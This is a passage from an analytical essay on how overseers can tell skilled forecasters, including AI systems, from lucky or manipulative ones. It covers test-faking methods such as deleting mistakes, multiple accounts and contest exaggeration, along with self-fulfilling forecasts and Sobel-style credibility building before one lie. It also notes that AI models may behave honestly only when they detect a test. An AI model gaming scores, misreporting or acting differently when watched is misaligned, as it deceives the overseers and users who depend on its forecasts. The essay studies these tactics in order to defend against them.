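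Another solution is to limit the forecaster's computing power. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a quick test in which the outcomes spell out a large number followed by its possible factors. The test fails any forecaster that didn't give a high probability to the correct factors when they appeared. A forecaster who knows the process passes, but an ignorant one would have to factor the number, so the test is hard to fake if factoring is hard. Limiting computing power doesn't protect ordinary calibration tests, because Foster and Hart's method passes them with hardly any computation.

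*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that an overseer with suitable prior beliefs can usually tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones by comparing the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcomes with the probability the overseer's beliefs gave them. The test wrongly rejects an informed forecaster when the overseer would soon have learned the true probabilities on its own. That seems acceptable, since such a forecaster has little to add.

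The most practical solution is to compare forecasters with each other. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) consider the occasions when one forecaster gives a 40% chance of a rise in unemployment and another gives 30%. Unemployment can't rise on both 40% and 30% of those occasions, so if this disagreement keeps recurring, at least one of them must fail the test. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes in the long run. Against such a rival, an ignorant forecaster fails for nearly all the processes that could generate the outcomes, in a technical sense of "nearly all".

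*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses an even simpler test, which compares two forecasters and picks the one with the better total log score. If one of them knows the true probabilities, the test picks that forecaster with any desired reliability after a fixed number of forecasts, unless the other's forecasts are nearly always close to those probabilities.

They also explain why comparing a forecaster with a rival makes such a difference. Suppose a coin toss before each event sets its probability at either 90% or 10%. A lone forecaster who can't see the coin and always says 50% is giving the correct probability based on what they know, so a fair test has to pass them. If a rival can see the coin, comparing the two shows how much information the first forecaster lacks.

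These tests need at least one informed forecaster. Foster and Vohra cite a result by Olszewski and Sandroni that if no forecaster knows the truth, they can all make false forecasts and still pass a test meant to identify one who does. A stricter version of Feinberg and Stewart's test almost never passes two ignorant forecasters together, although it also fails some experts. The stricter version works only if the forecasters randomise separately. Otherwise they could "act as one and manipulate the test", and an operator with two accounts could do this easily.

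### Why the Brier score is harder to fake

Good calibration removes only the calibration error from the Brier score. Lowering the rest of the score takes discrimination, which requires knowledge. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) therefore recommends testing experts by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone.

In the coin example, the forecaster who always says 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while the rival who sees the coin has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. About 14 questions are enough to detect this difference, according to the sample-size formula in the section on skill and luck.

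Randomising doesn't help here. If the rival knows the true probability q and the unskilled forecaster reports p, the unskilled forecaster's expected disadvantage is (p − q)². If it draws p at random, its average disadvantage is

(average p − q)² + variance of p

so the randomness that rescued it in the calibration test now makes its score worse.

However, this protection depends on the rival being well calibrated. Foster and Hart prove that anyone can beat a miscalibrated forecaster, without knowing the subject, by recalibrating its forecasts. Even using only the frequencies seen so far, recalibrating improves the score in the long run by at least the rival's calibration error. So a forecaster who beats a badly calibrated rival may only have studied the rival's record.

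A good Brier score also means little unless it is compared with another forecaster's score on the same questions, because scores depend on how hard the questions are. Foster and Vohra similarly argue that proper scoring rules in general are good for comparing two forecasters but can't show whether one forecaster is right about an unknown process.

### Choosing questions and deleting mistakes

The easiest way for an unskilled forecaster to earn a good record is to answer easy questions. Someone who says 97% where events happen 97% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029 just by knowing the base rate. Lower scores are better, and the superforecasters scored 0.083 on ForecastBench's market questions. A forecaster can also hide bad results by adding easy questions. If it answers 100 open questions with 50% and 900 of these easy ones with 97%, its average score is 0.051.

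Subtracting a good baseline removes this advantage. The 97% forecasts have an edge of 0.22 over a constant forecast of 50%, but none over a market price of 97%.

Deleted forecasts are a bigger problem, because they make even a correctly computed edge misleading. Suppose a forecaster answers 200 coin-flip questions, each time giving a random side an 80% chance. It is right on 100 and wrong on 100, for a Brier score of 0.34. It then deletes 75 of the mistakes. Of the remaining 125 forecasts, 100 are right, or 80%, so the record shows perfect calibration, a Brier score of 0.16 and an edge of 0.09 over a market price of 50%.

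Skipping a question in advance does less harm. If the forecaster can't tell which of its answers will be wrong, skipping questions doesn't raise its expected edge over a good market price. But withdrawing a forecast after bad news has much the same effect as deleting it. Counting missing answers as ties with the market isn't enough, since the forecaster above would still have an apparent edge of 0.056 over all 200 questions. It would be better to keep each forecaster's last answer in force until the question resolves.

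### Many accounts

An operator can get the same benefit by opening many accounts, without deleting anything. Suppose it opens 1,024 accounts to look good at predicting coin flips. It predicts heads on the first flip from half of them and tails from the other half. For the second flip, it splits the 512 accounts that were right in the same way, and so on. After ten flips, exactly one account has every prediction right. The operator advertises that account and never mentions the others.

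Each account's record is complete, and every forecast came before its outcome. An overseer who knew about all 1,024 accounts would expect one of them to do this well. But the usual corrections for picking the best of many require the number of accounts, and the operator has no reason to disclose it. Longer records make the trick less effective. Under Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's assumptions about noise, the luckiest of 1,024 unskilled accounts would seem to have an edge of about 0.026 after 350 forecasts, but only 0.008 after 3,500.

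Extra accounts can also influence a combined forecast before they have any record. If a platform averages forecasts from 274 bots equally and someone adds another 274 bots, that person controls half the weight in the average.

An operator with one account can also abandon it when its record is bad and start again under a new name. This is especially easy with AI systems, because developers often have honest reasons to release a new version.

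### Why newcomers start with little weight

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick worked out the consequences of "cheap pseudonyms", names that people can easily replace. Suppose an overseer gives newcomers a weight of 0.5 and cuts the weight of forecasters with bad records to 0.1. Anyone at 0.1 can open a new account and go back to 0.5, so the penalty affects only those who keep their names. To make bad records count, the overseer has to give newcomers no more than 0.1. Honest newcomers then get little weight because other people can start over, and the overseer loses the benefit of the honest newcomers' forecasts for a while.

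Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, notes that Friedman and Resnick also offer the alternative of making pseudonyms free but impossible to replace. Cryptography makes this possible without revealing who owns which name, but somebody still has to check that each participant gets only one. Prost also cites John Douceur's result that nobody can prevent fake accounts without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. For AI forecasters, the authority would have to check the operators, since one company can run any number of models.

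If nobody can check identities, an overseer can limit how much harm each new account can do. Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed a way to do this for recommender systems in *The Influence Limiter* (2007). Each account starts with a small reputation and takes its turn to change the current forecast. Its influence β is equal to its reputation, up to a maximum of 1. With the Brier score, the rules are

new forecast = (1 − β) × current forecast + β × account's forecast

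change in reputation = β × (Brier score of current forecast − Brier score of account's forecast)

An account therefore gains reputation only by improving on the overseer's current forecast, and copying that forecast earns nothing. Because the Brier score is convex, moving the forecast a fraction β of the way towards a bad answer worsens its score by at most β times the difference between the answer's score and the forecast's original score. The account loses at least as much reputation as the harm it does. Since its reputation can't go below zero, the net harm it does over its lifetime can't exceed its starting reputation.

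If each account starts with a reputation of 0.0001, the 1,024 accounts together can add at most 0.10 to the overseer's total Brier score across all questions. If the current forecast is 50% each time, an account that forecasts 100% or 0% and is right ten times in a row multiplies its reputation by 1.25¹⁰, or about 9, which still leaves its influence below 0.1%.

A low starting reputation also makes a good forecaster wait. If its forecasts are exactly right and it has an edge of 0.02 over current forecasts of 50%, it typically needs about 890 questions to reach full influence. Raising the starting reputation to 0.01 would halve the wait, but the 1,024 accounts could then do 100 times as much harm. I think the lower figure is better for a public platform. A hospital that has contracts with three known forecast suppliers can start them much higher.

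### Public commitments

Foresight Arena, the blockchain registry described at the start, prevents several of these tricks. Agents can't edit or delete a forecast once they commit to it. Every agent in a round gets the same seven or so markets and commits to all its answers at once, so it can't skip the hard ones. Agents also can't see one another's forecasts before the deadline, which stops them from copying or recalibrating a rival's answer from the same round.

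But an agent might still withhold a forecast. The registry records a prediction only when the agent reveals it, after the commitment deadline, so a round the agent never reveals would presumably go unscored. Before deciding whether to reveal, the agent may have seen useful news. Suppose an agent has no edge and its forecasts differ from the price by 15 percentage points. If it knew the outcomes and revealed only its winning rounds, it would show an average edge of about 0.045. Even if the news had a correlation of only 0.5 with its final score, revealing only the promising rounds would produce an apparent edge of about 0.023. Unrevealed commitments stay on the blockchain, so an overseer can count them and should be suspicious if there are many.

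Multiple accounts are harder to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that limiting each agent to one commitment and one reveal per round makes the system resistant to fake identities. But anyone with an Ethereum address can register, and new addresses are free. An operator with 1,024 addresses gets 1,024 commitments per round, and the arena pays the transaction fees. Prost points out that such limits work only if identities cost something. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also claim that agents can't report their records selectively. This holds for forecasts within a fully revealed account, but an operator with several accounts can still choose which one to show.

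A registration fee would help. At $10 per account, an honest operator would pay $10 and the operator of 1,024 accounts would pay $10,240, slightly more than the $10,000 the hospital would spend on back-up anaesthetic. The fee might protect one hospital, but not if the operator can show the same lucky account to fifty hospitals. A stronger safeguard is for the operator to name the account publicly before its first forecast, and for the overseer to ignore any account named later.

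## When does it pay a skilled forecaster to misreport?

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster that cares only about its expected score does best by reporting the probability it believes. If the forecast also affects whether it wins a prize, gains influence, attracts an audience or makes a sale, even a forecaster that knows the subject well can do better by reporting a different probability.

### Prizes for coming first

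Most forecasting contests rank people by a proper score and reward only those at the top. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate, moving their reports towards 0% or 100%.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and its rival believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first gets the better Brier score only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks is 20% likely. If the first reports 91% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which it thinks is 80% likely. Exaggerating worsens its expected Brier score by 0.11², or about 0.012, and raises its chance of winning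 by 60 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the forecaster values first place at more than about 0.02 Brier points.

The rival can respond with 92%, and the two can keep raising their forecasts in turn. If both care only about winning and a coin toss settles ties, they end up reporting 100% to the overseer, although one believes the probability is 80% and the other 90%.

When a question asks for a number and the closest forecast wins a prize, forecasters can improve their chance of winning by giving a slightly different number from everyone else. Suppose three forecasters all think a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If they all honestly report the average, 50, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize. If one says 49 while the others say 50, that forecaster is closest whenever the result is below 49.5, which is nearly half the time.

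Real contestants do this kind of thing. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on American college basketball run by the data-science platform Kaggle, modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The incentive to misreport is stronger when questions are related. Paleka and colleagues imagine an AI system in September 2024 answering questions about American politics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest system estimates the probability of each event under each possible winner, then averages the two, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. A system has a better chance of topping the leaderboard if it picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain.

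They illustrate this with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, every event in a set has a 2/3 chance of happening, and if it lands tails, every event has a 1/3 chance. Nobody sees the coin, so the honest forecast is 50% each time. These are the expected Brier scores (lower is better):

| Forecast on every question | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
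| 67% (bets on heads) | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 33% (bets on tails) | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but comes second whether the coin lands heads or tails. With enough questions, it will almost never finish first.

This can distort a leaderboard even if no developer intends it. If many systems lean different ways on the election, the top one will tend to be overconfident and lucky. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models bet in this way, since their answers often contradict one another. They recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own major events. If three periods each depend on an independent coin flip, a bold forecaster beats the honest one only by guessing all three correctly, which happens one time in eight. Using several periods therefore helps when there are few entrants, but among several hundred,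 some will probably guess right every time.

Exaggeration can sometimes help the overseer. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. This is probably because simple averages are often not extreme enough. An overseer who can correct this directly by extremising the average should still prefer honest forecasts.

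### A lottery that restores honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some misreports never change who wins.

Their solution is to choose the winner by lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

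1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is one minus the Brier score. The formula adapts an idea of Kilgour and Gerchak, who, in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, pay forecasters according to how far they beat the others' average. The chances always add up to 1, and each forecaster's chance rises in a straight line with its own score. Maximising the chance of winning is therefore the same as maximising the expected score, which requires honesty. In the first example, the forecaster who believes 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time by saying so, and 49.9% of the time by saying 91%.

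The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. With n forecasters, its chance of winning is at most 2/n, even if it is perfect and everyone else is as wrong as possible. With 100 forecasters and a realistic edge of 0.02 over the others, its chance is 1.02%, against 1% for an average entrant. For two forecasters and one question, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that makes honest reporting the best strategy can do better.

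With many questions, they suggest running one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but slowly. Suppose one of two forecasters scores 0.02 better per question on average, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. The better forecaster wins each lottery 51% of the time, so after 350 questions it takes the prize about 65% of the time. If both were honest, comparing their total scores would pick the better forecaster about 99% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 6,800 questions with lotteries, compared with about 150 using total scores.

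This second version also guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe that the questions are independent. The election example breaks that condition. The single lottery still guarantees honesty there, but it hardly favours the best forecaster. An overseer who only wants honest forecasts would probably do better to pay everyone according to their score instead of running a contest.

### Influence as the prize

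A forecaster may want its forecasts to carry more weight because the overseer rewards influence or because influence is useful in itself. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined opinion polls and published ratings of the pollsters. A pollster with a bad rating could lose business as well as weight in the average.

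They assume that each forecaster wants the highest expected weight after the next question. A standard version of multiplicative weights uses the rule

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss)

where η is the learning rate. If the loss is the absolute error, a forecaster who believes q and reports p has an expected loss of

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

This rises with p whenever q is below 50%, so a forecaster who believes 49% should report 0%. If another forecaster is certain that the event will happen, the overseer sees forecasts of 0% and 100%, which average 50%, although the forecasters' real beliefs average 74.5%.

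When forecasters report honestly, a simple weighted vote has at most about twice the best forecaster's total absolute error in the long run. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that strategic reporting can raise this to four times in the worst case. A different update rule removes the incentive to misreport and keeps the total error below about 3.4 times the best forecaster's, but they prove that no natural method can bring the overseer's error per question down to the best forecaster's.

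With the Brier score as the loss, the same standard rule rewards honest reporting. A forecaster's expected weight falls linearly as their expected Brier score gets worse, so they do best by getting the best expected Brier score, which means reporting what they believe. In general, the rule rewards honest reporting only if the number that multiplies the weight is itself a proper score.

The two updating rules described earlier fail that test. Bayesian averaging multiplies weights by the improper score from the example of the die, so a forecaster who wants the highest expected weight should answer 100% to anything it considers more likely than not. A forecaster who wants the highest expected logarithm of its weight, like a Kelly bettor, should be honest. The exponential rule with the Brier score rewards a smaller exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 80% should report about 90% at a learning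 rate of 1.05, and about 82% at a rate of 0.23, which suits ten forecasters and 350 questions.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that forecasters care about their share of the total weight, because doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence. When shares matter, even the standard rule with the Brier score slightly rewards misreporting. Suppose three forecasters have equal weights and the learning rate is 0.5. Two report 0%, and the third believes 50%. If the event happens, the other two each lose half their weight, so the same remaining weight gives the third a larger share of the total. It therefore does best by reporting about 53%, though this raises its expected share only from 38.55% to 38.57%.

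Their repair is to compare each forecaster with the group:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

The shares always add up to 1, so they don't need the rescaling that caused the problem. This is Lambert and colleagues' wagering scheme with influence in place of money, except that each forecaster wagers only a fraction η of its share, so one bad forecast can't wipe out the whole share. Freeman and colleagues prove that total regret is at most 2√(T ln N) for T questions and N forecasters. This bound is 2.8 times as large as the one for ordinary multiplicative weights.

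In practice the difference may be small. Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest with 267 games a season. It performed almost identically to the standard rule, although a version of the exponential rule beat both. They gave all the rules the same forecasts, so the test shows that the repair hardly hurts performance, but it doesn't measure how much an overseer gains from honest forecasts.

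The repair works only for forecasters who care only about their share after the next question. One who plans further ahead can still sometimes gain by misreporting, although the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples are negligible. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first method that makes honest reporting the best strategy over any time horizon and still has regret per question that shrinks towards zero. Before each question, the method goes back over all the earlier ones, picks a forecaster at random for each, and gives that forecaster a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. It then follows the forecaster with the fewest points.

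Like the repeated lottery, this method assumes that forecasters treat the questions as independent, and it discards a lot of information. Its regret grows with √N, where N is the number of forecasters, while that of ordinary multiplicative weights grows with √(ln N). For the 274 bots in Metaculus' summer tournament, these terms are 16.6 and 2.4. Both figures leave out constants and a factor that grows slowly with the number of questions. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no honest method can avoid the √N but haven't proved it.

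For most overseers, the choice of update rule probably matters less than avoiding weights that forecasters can set for themselves. Luo and colleagues warn that if an overseer weights language models by their stated confidence, the companies behind them can exaggerate that confidence.

### Looking good to an audience

Customers or employers often judge forecasters by impression instead of by a formula. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) covers this kind of reputation, contests and outright bias in a single framework. It explains why forecasters sometimes stay close to the consensus and sometimes move away from it.

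Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and an analyst's private research points to 4%. If the research and the consensus are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%. Clients who believe the analyst is honest can infer from that forecast that the research pointed to 4%, and they will later judge the research by comparing 4% with actual inflation. But the analyst expects inflation of 3%, so it would be better if clients thought the research had pointed to 3%. An honest analyst whose research pointed to 3% would forecast 2.5%, so the best report is 2.5%, halfway between the consensus and an honest forecast that already allowed for the consensus.

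Shading the forecasts works only while the clients believe they are honest. If the clients know about the shading, they will correct for it, and the analyst will want to shade further. In the theory, this stops only when forecasts become vague. The analyst might say "above 2%" without saying how far above. The forecasts are then no longer biased, but the clients have lost detail that no recalibration can recover.

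Winner-take-all contests create the opposite incentive. A forecaster who is right along with fifty others probably won't win, so a less likely answer that nobody else has chosen can offer a better chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who divided each answer's chance of being accurate by the number of competitors making similar predictions.

*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, tested the reputational theory in a laboratory. Evaluators judged how well informed reporters were by comparing their reports with what happened. As the theory predicts, reporters were more likely to be truthful when the outcome was more uncertain. If 95% of deliveries arrive on time, a forecaster with weak evidence of trouble still expects the next one to be on time, and predicting a delay will probably make it look poorly informed. When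 the chances of a delay are closer to even, following the evidence is also the best way to look well informed.

An audience can also dislike one kind of mistake more than another. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may turn a 5% chance of rain into 25% because the public hates unexpected rain. That worsens the expected Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04, which is more than a good AI system's advantage over a busy market. A company that sells AI forecasts has the same incentive if its customers complain about surprises and never calculate a score.

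### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that the Brier score is proper treats the event's probability as fixed. That assumption fails if people act on the forecast. Suppose the AI system publishes its forecast of a missed anaesthetic delivery, and other hospitals respond by ordering early, which drains the supplier's stock. The chance of a missed delivery becomes

5.6% + 0.2 × forecast

A forecast of 7% is self-consistent, because publishing it makes the chance exactly 7%. Its expected Brier score is 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.0651. But if the system publishes 0%, the chance falls to 5.6% and the expected score improves to 0.0560. The lower forecast makes the event rarer and so easier to predict, which lowers the expected score by more than the forecast's error raises it. A hospital that trusts the 0% won't buy back-up stock, although the real chance is above its threshold of 5%.

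Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score, there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast doesn't have the best expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, an honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never has the best expected score.

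They also limit how large the error can be. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability is at most half the forecast's influence. An influence of 0.2, as in the hospital example, allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points. If the forecast has hardly any influence, an overseer can ignore the problem.

Some situations have several self-consistent forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announced 10%, 60% or 90%, a run would become exactly that likely. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer 10%, which would probably save the bank. Under the formula Oesterheld and colleagues use, announcing 100% makes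 a run 94.6% likely and gets the best (lowest) expected score, 0.054.

For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error as small as the overseer likes if there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. However, the penalty for a small mistake then has to vary greatly with the forecast. With an influence of 0.5 and a maximum error of 0.01, the penalty near 67% has to be about 360 times the penalty for the same mistake near 50%. Every rule that keeps errors this small has this kind of imbalance. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

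A better solution may be to change how the forecaster learns. The system could treat the last observed probability as fixed, forecast that, see how the probability changes and repeat. Starting from 0%, the forecasts of a missed delivery would go to 5.6%, 6.7%, 6.9% and then towards 7%. The system never gains by steering the outcome, because it never takes its own influence into account. In the bank example, though, the result depends on the starting point, since any start below 60% leads to 10% and any start above it leads to 90%.

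Oesterheld and colleagues also find that a prediction market with many small traders settles close to a self-consistent price, because no single trader can influence the outcome much. This advantage over a single trusted forecaster doesn't depend on how much anyone knows. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a similar approach for overseers who ask what would happen under each possible action and then choose one. It has several predictors compete in a zero-sum game, so a predictor has less to gain from making the world easier to predict, since that helps its rivals as much as itself.

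### One profitable lie

The remaining reason to misreport is an outside interest, meaning a gain from what the overseer believes or does. The seller of back-up anaesthetic in earlier sections, for example, would accept a slightly worse score to make a sale. A good track record doesn't rule out such a forecaster, who can build one so that a later misreport is believed.

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an adviser who either shares the decision-maker's interests or has opposite ones, and the decision-maker can't tell which. An adviser with opposite interests does best to tell the truth for a while, so that the decision-maker comes to trust its advice more. When enough is at stake, the adviser lies, giving up its credibility for one large gain.

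An average score hardly registers such a lie. The Brier score on one question can't be worse than 1 or better than 0, so over 400 questions a single false forecast changes the average by at most

1/400 = 0.0025

The noise in the average is larger. With a standard deviation of 0.065 per question, the lower of the two figures used earlier for an edge, the standard error after 400 questions is 0.0033, and with 0.15 it is 0.0075. A forecaster also rarely needs to lie so extremely. Raising a forecast from 2% to 7% is enough to sell the hospital its back-up stock, but it worsens the expected average by only about 0.000006, and no single outcome can expose it.

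A longer record doesn't necessarily show that an operator will stay honest. Suppose 10% of operators plan to lie when a valuable question comes up, and they answer honestly until then. After 400 honest answers to minor questions, the chance that a given operator plans to lie is still 10%, because the trustworthy operators gave honest answers too. The record is good evidence of skill, but it is evidence of good intentions only if a dishonest operator would have been tempted to lie on some of those questions. There is evidence that AI models can often tell tests from real use, so a model could in principle be honest on the questions that build its record and lie on the ones that matter.

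A stake applies to the important question itself. It deters a lie if

extra expected loss from lying > gain from the lie

With a Brier-score stake worth $b per point, a forecaster who believes q and reports p expects to lose an extra $b(p − q)². The stake deters a lie that would bring in $10,000 only if b is more than 10,000/(p − q)².

| Size of the lie | Stake needed per Brier point |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | $4,000,000 |
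| 20 percentage points | $250,000 |
| 50 percentage points | $40,000 |
| 100 percentage points | $10,000 |

Fairly small stakes are therefore enough to deter outrageous lies, but deterring small lies takes very large stakes. An overseer is most vulnerable when the honest forecast falls just on the side of the decision threshold that the forecaster doesn't want, because a small lie is then enough to change the decision. The hospital is an example, since its threshold is 5% and the honest forecast is 2%.

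The forecaster's wealth limits how large a stake can usefully be. At $4 million per point, even an honest operator who says 2% would owe about $3.8 million if the delivery failed. Few would accept a 2% chance of that for one hospital's business. A stake too large for the forecaster to pay also creates a new reason to misreport. An operator with only $1 million would lose everything after a missed delivery whether it had said 0% or 7%. Its forecast would affect its losses only if the delivery arrived, so, ignoring any effect on the sale, it would do best to say 0%.

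Nobody can lose more than they have, so a stake can't deter a lie that is profitable enough. If a lie raises the chance of forfeiting the stake by 50 percentage points, no stake can deter an operator with $1 million from a lie that would earn it more than $500,000. The gain can also grow while the stake stays the same. If an operator could earn $10,000 by lying to one hospital, it could earn $500,000 by telling the same lie to fifty, so a stake just large enough for one hospital would be fifty times too small.

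Future business can also serve as a stake, without a deposit. Suppose an operator earns $6,000 a year in profit from the hospital's subscription and expects it to continue indefinitely. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth $120,000 today. If the hospital has a 5% chance of discovering the lie and would then cancel, the expected loss is $6,000, which is less than the $10,000 sale. Audits could raise the chance of discovery, and above 8.3% the lie would no longer pay. But this protection disappears as the relationship nears its end. An operator who plans to close the service next month, or relaunch it under another name, has almost no future business to lose.

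## Does a record carry over to other questions and new models?

A good record on one kind of question is usually some evidence of skill on another, but the evidence gets weaker as the questions become less alike. Suppose the hospital's AI system has a proven edge on questions about economic data that resolve within three months. The hospital might ask it about drug deliveries (a new subject), about deliveries in five years (a longer horizon), or about what would happen if it changed supplier (a different form of question). The developer may also have replaced the model that produced the record.

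### Other subjects

Human forecasting skill carries across subjects fairly well. Most of the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, although the questions changed. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a harder test, comparing superforecasters with specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts who answered questions in their own field. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

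However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Part of the skill that carried over may have been a habit of expecting little change, which works in most fields but fails in fast-moving ones.

Skill in a fast-moving field may not carry over to other fields either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents and was about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. But he also predicted a bigger surge of AI propaganda than occurred, and an internet split into ideological camps. This is only one forecaster, and his essay gave few probabilities to score. Still,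 Nardo offers the plausible explanation that people predicted AI capabilities well by taking trend lines seriously, and that politics has few trend lines to extend.

For AI forecasters, the best cross-subject data come from simulations. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to forecast events in a city-building game, the strategy game Freeciv and a simulated epidemic. They ran each world forward 1,000 times from the same saved state, so they could compare a forecast with the event's actual probability instead of with a single outcome.

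The models ranked similarly in the three simulations, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.82. But most of this agreement reflected general ability. After Lee and colleagues controlled for each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlations fell to between 0.14 and 0.43, and none was clearly different from zero. Once a model's general benchmark scores were known, its forecasting record in one simulation therefore did little to help predict its performance in another, although 24 models are too few to rule out a useful effect.

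Model rankings can reverse even within one subject. In Freeciv, the models that did best on rare events tended to do worst on events with middling probabilities (a correlation of −0.70), because some models gave lower probabilities to everything. In the city game, the two rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.76). Missed deliveries are rare, so the hospital should look at the system's record on rare events before its overall score.

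There is less evidence about real-world subjects. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* offers the guess that bots are very slightly better than top humans in finance and very slightly worse elsewhere. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, expert human forecasters found that leading AI agents mainly failed at judging political and business leaders' incentives and whether those leaders would do what they had announced. This could matter to the hospital if its forecast depends on a supplier's promise to reopen a factory. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that giving models news articles made them more accurate in some subjects and less accurate in others, where they gave too much weight to rumours and recent events.

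### Longer horizons

Philip Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. In his earlier study of experts, accuracy had fallen towards chance by about five years ahead. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, contrasts this with a 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues, in which experts' 25-year forecasts of slow-moving political variables had a Brier score of 0.07. That score may reflect little skill, because if the events happened 8% of the time, a constant answer of 8% would score 0.074. The study's comparison of specialists with generalists is more informative. Specialists did better on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders, so how quickly skill fades seems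 to depend on the subject.

Forecasting habits that fail in the long run can also score well over a short record. The Samotsvety essay describes a hypothetical world with a 2% chance of a catastrophic pandemic each year. There is a 55% chance that 30 years pass without one, and a forecaster who said 0% every year would then have a slightly better Brier score than one who correctly said 2%, though a single pandemic would reverse their ranking.

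The 2022 tournament tested whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was related to their views on long-run risks. If the more accurate forecasters had mostly expected low risks by 2100, we would have a reason to favour low estimates. But the correlations between accuracy and views on the various risks were all close to zero, and none was significant. The test was weak because only 38 questions had resolved and the average accuracy of the expert and superforecaster groups differed by at most 0.18 standard deviations. The result gives no reason to favour either high or low estimates, but it doesn't show that accurate forecasters are bad at long-range questions. More of the questions will resolve in 2030. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, identify the underlying problem as slow feedback and a lack of good short-run proxies for the outcomes that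 matter.

AI forecasters have hardly any long-range record yet, although Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench asks about periods of up to ten years. An earlier Freeciv experiment in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gives some idea of how well a short-range record carries over. It compared 30 models' accuracy in the game with their scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.17 for 150 turns and 0.48 for 210 turns. The rise at the end suggests that these figures are noisy, but a short-range record was most useful for short-range questions.

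Models also consistently underestimated how far quantities could grow at long range. A result should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile about 25% of the time. In the later Freeciv experiment, results exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time at 150 turns. In historical American measles data, cases exceeded it 82% of the time at 20 weeks.

### Conditional and causal questions

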